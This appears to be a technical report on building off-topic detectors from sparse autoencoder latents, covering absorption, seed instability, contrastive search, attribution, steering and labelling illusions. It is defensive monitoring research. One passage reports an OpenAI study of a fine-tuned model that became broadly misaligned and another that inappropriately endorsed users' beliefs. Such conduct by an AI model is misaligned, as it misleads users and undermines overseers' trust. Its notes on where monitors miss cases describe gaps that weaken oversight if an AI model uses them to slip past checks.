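An off-topic detector could develop such a hole for website boilerplate, like cookie notices or invitations to subscribe, which sometimes appears in a model's answers. In chat data, boilerplate in an answer almost always means that the answer is off-topic, so a boilerplate latent could absorb the mismatch feature. The same might happen with song lyrics. The counts below are invented.

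| Kind of answer | Number of answers | Mismatch latent fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic, drifts to another subject | 700 | 665 |
| Off-topic, turns into website boilerplate | 200 | 0 |
| Off-topic, turns into song lyrics | 100 | 3 |
| On-topic | 1,000 | 10 |

The latent fires on 678 answers, of which 668 are off-topic, so its precision is 98.5%. Its recall is 67% and its AUROC is about 0.83. It catches 95% of one kind of off-topic answer and almost none of the other two, a difference that these overall scores don't show.

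Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Here the top 50 would probably all be answers that drifted to another subject, which would support the label "off-topic". Reading further down the list would never turn up a cookie notice, because the latent's value on those is zero. If the model later changed so that 90% of its off-topic answers were boilerplate, the latent's recall would fall below 10%.

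### Narrow dictionaries have a different problem

Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrow ones cause another distortion, which they call feature hedging. When an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, its latent mixes in part of the other, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly.

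The simplest test of hedging used an SAE with one latent and data with two features. The second feature appeared only alongside the first, in 20% of the first's occurrences. The latent learned the first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second. When the two features tended not to appear together, the latent included a negative amount of the second. Raising the L1 penalty fixed neither case. Unlike absorption, hedging affects the encoder and decoder in the same way, so the latent becomes worse for both detection and steering.

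To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, trained it further and checked whether the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but the widest, with 65,536, still had some. A mismatch latent in a narrow dictionary would probably contain a little of whatever often accompanies off-topic text, such as an abrupt change of subject.

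A strong sparsity penalty can also erase specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this case, in which related features such as "apple" and "pear" collapse into one shared "fruit" direction. For a penalty of λ per active latent and k related features active at once, they calculate that the shared direction becomes cheaper when

λ > α² k / (k − 1)

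Here α measures how far each specific feature departs from the shared direction. With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two active features and about 0.31 for five, so larger groups merge under a weaker penalty. On synthetic data, the switch to merging occurred within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

If SAEs found the units a model really uses, dictionaries of different sizes should at least be compatible. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, from 768 to 98,304 latents. They moved latents one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the new latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rose, the latent mostly repeated what was already there.

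Both kinds were common. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, and 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary met this criterion. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the 768-latent dictionary has no similar latent.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one is active at a time, which is sparser. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split the "Albert Einstein" latent into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a latent's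 parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed, which sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs in each pair to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

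The two SAEs trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the two SAEs had 32,000 latents each and shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

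Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run was unrelated to law. But a clear meaning is limited evidence that the model uses the feature, since Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same interpretability scores from dictionaries whose directions they had fixed at random.

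More recent work makes the seed problem look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. As groups, they often span the same few dimensions in every run, but each SAE divides those dimensions differently. So if a promising off-topic latent has no counterpart in a second dictionary, several latents there may still together span its direction.

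### The case for stable, atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that dictionaries converge if they are large enough and have enough active latents. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding up at most K "atoms" from a fixed list. They prove that this list is essentially unique if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every text exactly must use at least 2K latents for some texts.

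Real dictionaries have fewer latents than there are atoms and only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle" for such dictionaries. With m latents and suitable sparsity, a dictionary recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Increasing m lowers this threshold, so the dictionary recovers rarer atoms and keeps the common ones. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular dictionary will contain a particular feature.

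On this theory, splitting is a temporary stage that ends as the SAE gets more latents. For example, an SAE with one latent for the atoms "pet", "dog" and "cat" learns a general pet direction. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for all pets. With three, it can have one latent for each atom, so the general pet latent returns.

Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

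They also examined hierarchies of places, species and word beginnings. On average, they recovered both general and specific features best at the two largest sizes. The clearest example is the latent for words that start with "a" in Google's embedding model. The table shows its recall on four groups of these words.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
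| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the general latent. At 131,072, the general latent reappeared, alongside specific ones for all four groups. But the largest dictionary had 128 active latents per text, while the smallest ones had 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the small dictionaries to 128 as well, the dip disappeared. The main cause was therefore probably too few active latents (a low L0) rather than the wrong dictionary size.

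This helps reconcile the theory with the first-letter results, where absorption was worst in the sparsest dictionaries. Under an L1 penalty, the combined latent incurs a smaller penalty at any dictionary size. With TopK, which Peng and colleagues used, absorption helps only when few latents can be active. The seed results are compatible too. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents shared by all nine runs were those that fire most often. A 4,096-latent dictionary consists mostly of common features, whereas their dictionaries were 8 to 32 times as large and would have contained many more rare ones.

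Peng and colleagues haven't tested the theory on the residual stream of a model that writes text, so it is too early to rely on it for off-topic detection. Even if the theory holds there, it favours features that are common in the training data. Off-topic answers are rare in ordinary chat logs, so a mismatch feature might appear only in a very large dictionary.

### Checking a latent for gaps

The first check is to look for the same latent in dictionaries of other widths and, if possible, from other seeds. Similar decoder directions aren't enough to establish a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. In practice, similarity in direction often agrees with similarity in firing, and Leask and colleagues found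 a close relationship between the two at cosine similarities above 0.5. But a detector depends on when a latent fires, so it makes sense to compare activation values on the same set of answers.

Comparing latents one-to-one can also miss a split. In the idealised case that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, when a latent splits into n equal parts, its activation similarity to each part is 1/√n, or 0.5 for four parts. A user with a cutoff of 0.7 would conclude that the latent had disappeared, although its four successors together fire on exactly the same text.

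Testing the effect of the random seed usually requires training a second SAE. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection may make latents look more stable than they are. Sparsity is also worth testing, and *SAEBench* recommends covering L0 values from 20 to 200.

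Next, the user can add latents one at a time, as in the test for the letter L, and see whether recall jumps. In the invented example above, suppose the boilerplate latent fires on 190 of the 200 boilerplate answers and on five more on-topic ones. Flagging an answer when either latent fires raises recall from 67% to 86% and F1 from 0.80 to 0.92, while precision falls only from 98.5% to 98.3%. A jump that large shows that the first latent covered only part of the concept. The absence of a jump is much weaker evidence that it covered the whole concept. In the first-letter experiments, an absorbing latent often covered a single word, so adding it barely changed F1 even when dozens of such latents together left a large gap in the first latent's coverage.

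The off-topic answers on which the latent does not fire are therefore worth reading. If they have something in common, the user can look for latents that fire on them and whose decoder directions have a positive cosine similarity to the main latent's. The similarity may be low. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a similarity of around ±0.02, and most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found had similarities between 0.05 and 0.15. A similarity of 0.03 could easily be chance, so it needs support from an ablation test.

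Related latents can then be pooled by adding up what each contributes along the general direction p:

score = z₁ (d₁ · p) + z₂ (d₂ · p) + …

Here z is a latent's value and d is its decoder direction. In the two-feature example, the general latent is zero on the activation (1, 1), but the specific latent contributes 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, so the pooled score is as high as it would have been without absorption. Each latent added to the pool may cause false alarms, so the user should choose the pool on one set of answers and measure its performance on another. A linear probe, which uses the activation directly, avoids the problem of missing latents but needs labelled examples.

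A Matryoshka SAE reduces the problem during training. On the first-letter test, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka version, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka version needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. They also followed a "female words" latent in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, it fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, it no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which each had their own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general one that still fired on the names.

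The drawback is more hedging, because the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow dictionaries. Tests on artificial data with known features also gave mixed results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents of the five designs they compared. In a harder test by Korznikov and colleagues, where many features were very rare, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, compared with 43% for TopK. A Matryoshka dictionary is therefore a good choice for a general concept that occurs often in the training text, but it may not contain a rare one.

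## Searching for latents that mark off-topic text

A dictionary has too many latents to read one by one. Contrastive search narrows them down by ranking how differently each one activates on two sets of text. The blog post *contrastive feature search* explains the method with an example from Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA. To find latents for coding regions, the stretches of DNA that encode proteins, researchers averaged the activation of each of 32,768 latents over coding regions and over non-coding regions. They subtracted the second average from the first and kept the ten or so latents with the largest differences.

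The subtraction matters because the most active latents in coding regions may not be specific to coding. If the DNA came from a bacterium, they might respond to any bacterial DNA. Likewise, the most active latents on off-topic answers would mostly be active on any answer, for example because they respond to numbered steps.

### The procedure

For off-topic text, the two sets consist of the same answers paired with different prompts.

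1. Write prompts on varied subjects, let the model answer them normally, and discard poor answers.
2. Pair each answer with its own prompt, then shuffle the answers so that each one follows a wrong prompt.
3. Format every pair as a conversation and run it through the model, which only processes the text and writes nothing new.
4. Apply the SAE at each token of the answer and pool each latent's values into one number per pair.
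5. Rank the latents by the difference between the matched and shuffled pairs.

McKenzie and colleagues used 38 prompts and a search tool from Goodfire to find 26 latents, which they first called off-topic detectors.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe the last two steps exactly. They pooled by taking a latent's highest value on any token, calculated Cohen's d for each latent, and kept the 100 latents with the highest d. The pooled standard deviation s in that calculation comes from

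s² = ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts in the two groups and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. Ranking by AUROC, or by how much more often a latent fired in one group, gave similar results.

Ma and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text instead of using shuffled pairs. The top 100 latents had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset. But the two kinds of text use different words. When the researchers inserted a few of a latent's strongest tokens into web text, 45% to 90% of the top latents became significantly more active. A large d in such a search is therefore only a reason to investigate a latent further.

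### What shuffling cancels

Both groups contain the same answers, and each prompt appears once in each group, so a latent that responds only to the answer or only to the prompt has a d of zero. So does a latent whose pooled value is the sum of one part from the prompt and one from the answer. A latent can have a nonzero d only if its response depends on how the prompt and answer are paired.

However, a latent can respond to the combination of question and answer without representing mismatch. Suppose an omelette latent's pre-activation gets 1 from an omelette question, 1 from an omelette answer and −0.5 from the bias. Its value on the matched omelette pair is 1.5. Shuffling puts the omelette question and answer in different pairs, and the latent's value is 0.5 on each. The total falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so the latent is more active on on-topic text even though it only tracks omelettes. One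 such pair among 38 has little effect on d, but a broader latent, for cooking or calculation, could be relevant to several prompts.

The sign of the difference therefore matters. According to *Accessing Features*, Goodfire's documentation for the tool, the contrast function returns two lists of latents, one for each dataset. Merging the lists would put latents that are more active on on-topic text among the supposed off-topic detectors.

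Some wrong prompts are also similar enough to the original that the answer still partly fits. For example, the 38 prompts include one about writing a business plan and another about writing a business proposal. Repeating the shuffle helps because each answer can be paired with 37 wrong prompts, which gives 1,406 mismatched pairs in total. These pairs are far from independent, though, because they use the same 38 answers.

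### What shuffling leaves uncontrolled

In every shuffled pair, the subject changes abruptly between the user's turn and the model's. A latent that detects such changes would separate the groups perfectly without responding to whether the answer fits. The model would also have been very unlikely to write the shuffled answer after its new prompt, so a latent for surprising text could separate the groups well too.

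Sparsity may make a latent for the break more likely than one for the mismatch. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified activation made up of a cue that always lies along the same direction and a part that varies over many directions. If both have strength 1, the L1 penalty λ is 0.4 and the variable part covers 100 directions, their theorem implies that the sparse code keeps 64% of the cue's squared strength but, on average, at most about 5% of the variable part's. An abrupt break may look much the same whatever the subjects are, like the cue, while the relation between a question about coffee and an answer about fractions may change with both subjects, like the variable part. The theorem assumes an ideal dictionary, so it only suggests what a trained SAE might do.

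One control is a prompt in which the user changes the subject. After "Explain how to fold a fitted sheet. Actually, never mind that, how do I make an omelette?", an answer about omelettes is on-topic. If a latent fires as strongly there as on a real mismatch, it probably marks the change of subject rather than off-topic text. Another control leaves out about the first 20 tokens of the answer to see whether the difference in activation remains.

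The pooling method can change which latents rank highest. Suppose that in a 300-token answer, one latent has a value of 2 on the first six tokens and another has a value of 0.3 on half of the tokens, with both at zero elsewhere. Max pooling gives 2 and 0.3, but averaging gives 0.04 and 0.15, so the order reverses. The first latent could be marking the break, and the second is closer to what a monitor should use. Max pooling is better for detecting a brief digression, but it can cause false alarms on long answers because they have more chances to reach a high value. Shuffling can't reveal this problem because both groups contain answers of the same lengths.

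Activation vectors may also be longer in one group than in the other. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes a search in Gemma 3 4B for latents that distinguish, for example, coherent statements from contradictory ones. Several candidates fired on nearly every prompt, and their values had correlations of up to 0.91 with the length of the activation vector. If surprising text lengthens these vectors, such latents will rank highly in a search for mismatch. Comparing each candidate's value with the vector's length would show which candidates track length.

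The largest gap is between shuffled answers and real drift. A shuffled answer is fluent and complete but wrong from its first word, whereas a drifting one starts well and leaves the topic gradually, often through related subjects. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) had a similar difficulty with answerability, which is also a relation between two texts: whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The unanswerable examples in one of their datasets, BoolQ, were made by recombining passages and questions, much as shuffling does. Latents found with this dataset transferred poorly to others, and the researchers note that it contains only one type of unanswerability.

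The main search used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. The best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, but their accuracy on other datasets varied widely. At one layer, the dictionary had good latents for several of these datasets, but the SQuAD search hadn't found them. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. A search for off-topic latents should therefore include examples of several kinds of failure, such as answers that change subject halfway and answers to a slightly different question.

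### How many latents pass by chance

If a dictionary has 65,536 latents and none of them is related to mismatch, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 3,277 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.00000076 for each latent. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%.

Large effects also occur by chance in small samples. If latent values were normally distributed, about 55 of the 65,536 latents would have a d above 0.8 or below -0.8 in a comparison of 38 answers with 38 unrelated ones. A latent would need a d of about 1.25 in either direction to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

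Shuffled pairs allow a more sensitive comparison because each answer appears in both groups. For each latent, one can count the answers on which its value is higher after the wrong prompt. If the prompt made no difference, increases and decreases would be equally likely. For a latent that changes on all 38 answers, at least 34 of the changes would have to be in the same direction to meet the Bonferroni threshold. Answers on which the latent is zero both times don't count, and a latent that changes on fewer than 22 answers can't pass, so the test would miss any latent that rarely fires, however reliable it was.

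Removing dead and very rare latents before the comparison reduces the number of tests. A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the latents selected. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations with one another but no link to the property of interest. The method selects a latent only if it predicts the property clearly better than its copy. Of 512 very active latents in the small model Pythia-70M, it selected 129 for sentiment at a target rate of 10%, which allows up to about 13 false positives on average. The guarantee depends on a model of how latent values are distributed, and Enkhbayar used a bell-curve approximation, which fits sparse values poorly.

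The simplest safeguard is to test the candidates on new prompts. If 100 useless latents reach this stage, about five will pass a test at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 100 tests lowers the threshold to a manageable 0.0005. The new prompts also give a fairer estimate of d, which usually falls on new data because a latent ranks first partly by luck. New prompts that resemble the old ones protect against chance, but not against a confound such as the abrupt break.

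### Comparing the topics of the prompt and the answer

Another approach doesn't need a mismatch latent. It compares the topic latents active in the prompt with those active in the answer. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, provide a theoretical basis for this. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, for example 70% cooking and 30% travel. They assume that a document's embedding, a single vector for the whole text, is a sum of topic directions plus noise:

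D = s(θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + …) + noise

Here s is the overall strength, w₁ is the direction for topic 1 and θ₁ is that topic's share. They show that, under certain assumptions, finding the most probable topic strengths means minimising the SAE loss with an L1 penalty. A latent's value is then sθ, and dividing it by the sum of all latent values gives its topic's share.

In tests on five text collections, they grouped each SAE's 3,072 latents into 50 to 500 topics. A language model judged these topics more coherent than those from eight other topic models.

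One could measure the overlap between a prompt and an answer by taking the smaller of the two shares for each topic and adding up the results:

overlap = min(θ₁ᵖ, θ₁ʳ) + min(θ₂ᵖ, θ₂ʳ) + …

Here p is the prompt and r is the response. Suppose the prompt is 60% probability and 40% teaching. A response that is 50% probability, 30% teaching and 20% dice has an overlap of 0.8. A response that is 70% body positions and 30% teaching has an overlap of 0.3.

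Measuring the overlap between the prompt's latents and the answer's needs no examples of off-topic text and could work for subjects nobody anticipated. But a short question activates few topic latents, and a good answer often introduces new ones. Feature splitting makes this worse because the prompt and the answer may activate different narrow latents for the same subject, so it makes sense to group latents first. Attention can also carry the prompt's topics into the activations of an off-topic answer and raise the overlap. Running the answer through the model without the prompt would prevent that. Finally, a history of probability theory would overlap heavily with a question about how to calculate a probability, even though it wouldn't answer the question.

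Girrbach and Akata don't test the comparison of prompts with answers, and no one appears to have published a test of this overlap as an off-topic detector. The closest work is *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* by Mallagundla and Patel (2026). They trained small classifiers on latents from the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B to label each token with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. The training data came from 10,000 synthetic conversations whose prompts asked about one to four topics.

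They then let Gemma answer 1,000 test prompts and measured purity, the share of an answer's tokens that the classifier assigned to a requested topic. Purity depended heavily on how they chose the latents. For one classifier on the 4B model, it was 69% with the latents that had the largest total activation and 95% with the latents whose average activation differed most between topics, relative to the spread within topics. As in the DNA example, a very active latent may be of little use for telling two groups apart.

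Mallagundla and Patel also removed the passage on one requested topic from an answer and left the prompt unchanged. On average, the classifiers assigned the missing topic to only 1% to 4% of the remaining tokens, so they weren't simply repeating the prompt's topics. The classifiers had no category for "none of these", so they mostly labelled jokes and small talk as general news. Flagging tokens on which the classifier was less confident gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.92, depending on the classifier and the latents. Classifiers trained directly on activations were about as accurate as those trained on latents, but larger. The experiments didn't include gradual drift.

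### Ranking latents by their effect on the output

Contrastive search finds latents that accompany a behaviour, whether or not they influence it. Attribution instead estimates how much each latent contributes to what the model writes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a version they used at OpenAI.

They start with a prompt and a completion, the text the model wrote after it. The loss L is low when the model considers the completion probable. For each token of the prompt, they ask how much L would rise if the activation x had only an average amount of a latent's decoder direction d. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every latent, and their dictionaries typically have 2 million. They approximate it with the gradient g, which gives the rate at which L changes as each entry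 of x changes:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((x − x̄) · d)

Here x̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The second factor is how far x exceeds the average along d, and −(g · d) is how much each additional unit along d lowers the loss. If g · d is −0.5 and x is 2 units above average along d, the attribution is 1. Removing this excess would raise the loss by about 1, making the completion about 37% as probable as before. One gradient calculation is enough for all the latents. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between x and x̄.

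To isolate a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract the second completion's attribution from the first's. They average the difference over the prompt's tokens and many such pairs.

OpenAI's first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. From 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, the researchers selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with each latent, trying to make the misaligned model behave better and the aligned one behave worse, and GPT-5 graded the results. More of the latents selected by attribution changed behaviour in the intended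 direction, and their average effect was larger. The second case study, which used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, had the same outcome.

This is good evidence for using attribution to find latents that cause a behaviour. It is weaker evidence against contrastive search, because the activation difference was between two models rather than two sets of text, and because steering measures influence on the output, which is what attribution estimates. Neither case study tested whether the latents could detect anything.

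For off-topic text, the two methods serve different purposes. Attribution over pairs of drifting and normal answers would find latents that make the model drift, perhaps because it has misinterpreted an ambiguous word in the prompt. A latent that activates in response to the drift, without affecting what the model writes, would have an attribution near zero. But if the model restarts its answer, attribution could identify latents that made the restart more likely. The drifting answers should come from the model itself. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise against using arbitrary text or another model's completions, and this advice would also rule out shuffled answers.

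### Steering and ablation

Attribution is an approximation, so the direct test is to change the activations while the model writes. Steering adds a fixed amount of a latent's decoder direction at every token:

x ← x + b d

Ablation subtracts what the latent currently contributes:

x ← x − z d

The experimenter chooses the strength b, and z is the latent's value at that token. Ablation therefore has no effect at tokens where z is zero.

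Ablating a latent is also different from removing its direction. If shrinkage has made z too low, ablation leaves some of the activation's component along d. Subtracting (x · d) d removes the whole component, including whatever other latents contributed to it.

A strength b that barely changes the answer for one latent can produce nonsense for another, so McKenzie and colleagues set b separately for each latent. They aimed for a value at which another language model gave first attempts at an answer an average score of 30 out of 100.

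An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret, because other latents may support the same behaviour. In its first Llama dictionary, Goodfire often found several latents that fired on similar text. Strengthening one was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, but preventing it frequently required suppressing more than one. Later layers might also restore what an ablation removes. Even a latent that truly has no effect on the behaviour could be a good off-topic detector, since monitoring uses only its activation.

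## Naming a latent and testing whether the name holds

A monitor uses only a latent's activation, so its user has to know what that activation means. McKenzie and colleagues first called all 26 latents from their search "off-topic detectors", although the search had shown only that these latents separated matched pairs from shuffled ones. Calling them detectors is a much broader claim because it also covers answers that nobody has read yet. Researchers call a label an interpretability illusion when it fits the examples someone has inspected but fails on other examples or under a control.

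### How a latent gets its label

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE and record where each latent fires. For each latent, a language model called the explainer receives 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second language model, the scorer, uses only this description to predict where the latent fires in other passages.

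There are several ways to score the predictions. In simulation, the scorer predicts the activation value at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In detection, the scorer only decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether the latent activates on them. Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. People's ratings of 81 labels had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

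The short passages are a serious problem for off-topic detection. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to poorly describe latents that depend on longer contexts, as a mismatch latent does. Thirty-two tokens from the middle of an answer don't include the question, so neither the explainer nor the scorer could detect that the answer is off-topic. Even if the latent detected mismatches perfectly, the explainer would describe something else that the passages share, perhaps "cooking instructions". An automatic label that doesn't mention relevance is therefore only weak evidence against a candidate.

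Explainers also write labels that are too vague to test. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters labels with a language model, which gives the lowest mark to lists of unrelated items and to descriptions too broad to use. The model is also instructed not to reward a label that only describes the topic of the whole sentence.

The score of a single latent depends heavily on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one choice at a time. They measured stability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between latents that persist when the choice changes. For detection scores, the correlation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus when they reworded the labels, but only 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew different passages from the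 same text collection. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than chance would predict.

Average detection scores barely changed, so they are still usable for describing a whole dictionary. Anyone choosing a single latent should score it on several draws. Detection is also safer than fuzzing, which was unreliable under every change, even rewording the label.

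### When the strongest examples mislead

The best-known interpretability illusion was found in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they began with a date, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

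The researchers then had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons and for 27 of 33 random directions, but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Random directions produce patterns partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction leads to a different neighbourhood in each one.

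Unlike these neurons, SAE latents are zero on most text, but their top examples can also be misleading. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest activations were specific and described those passages well, but were less accurate on weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range of activations were more accurate on the weak ones, though some were too broad to be useful.

Weak activations often matter most for a detector because there are so many of them. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 of 10,000 answers. The 100 strongest activations are all on off-topic answers, but only 200 of the other 900 are. Someone who reads the top 20 will think the latent fires only on off-topic answers. But if a detector flags every answer on which the latent fires, 70% of its flags will be wrong. Flagging only the top 100 avoids those errors but misses two-thirds of the off-topic answers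 on which the latent fires.

The remedy is to sample the whole range of activations, both when writing the label and when testing it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations. It then tests the label on separate articles, using up to 50 passages where the latent fires, drawn from all four quarters, and 50 random passages where it doesn't. The test also includes a harder set of passages where the latent is silent but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires.

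These harder passages test whether a label is too broad. If a latent fires only on egg recipes, the label "food" would do well against random passages where the latent doesn't fire, because few of them mention food, but it would do badly against passages about bread.

### Texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent

A label can also describe every text on which the latent fires and still be misleading, because the latent fails to fire on many other texts that fit the label. Ordinary scores rarely reveal this. Suppose one passage in 100,000 is about watermelons, and a latent fires on half of those passages. A detection test with 50 random passages on which the latent is silent will almost certainly include none about watermelons, so the label "watermelons" can get a perfect score.

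*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how reliably a latent fires on passages similar to those known to activate it. A language model is given 15 short passages that activate the latent and asked to write ten new ones of the same kind. Sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which the latent fires. The method doesn't use a label, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

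One study measured the sensitivity of latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. A latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages, written to resemble those that originally activated it, that also activate it. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new passages were similar to the originals, people compared the two without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

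About 6% of the well-labelled latents failed to activate on at least half of the texts that fit their labels. Absorption is one cause. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Wider dictionaries were also less sensitive in seven other SAE designs, including Matryoshka.

These figures may be too optimistic for complex latents. Tian and colleagues kept only latents that fire fairly often and still fire when the passage is shortened to about 21 tokens. This removed 79% of the latents they sampled. A mismatch latent would probably fail the second condition because the shortened passage would rarely include the question. Testing one would require the language model to write whole conversations instead of short passages.

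### High scores from an untrained model

If labels describe what a language model has learned, they should score badly on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version, they replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the normal and randomised models, labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

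In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions scored about the same. The randomised versions did relatively poorly only in the smaller models. In another control, every occurrence of a word got a new random starting vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

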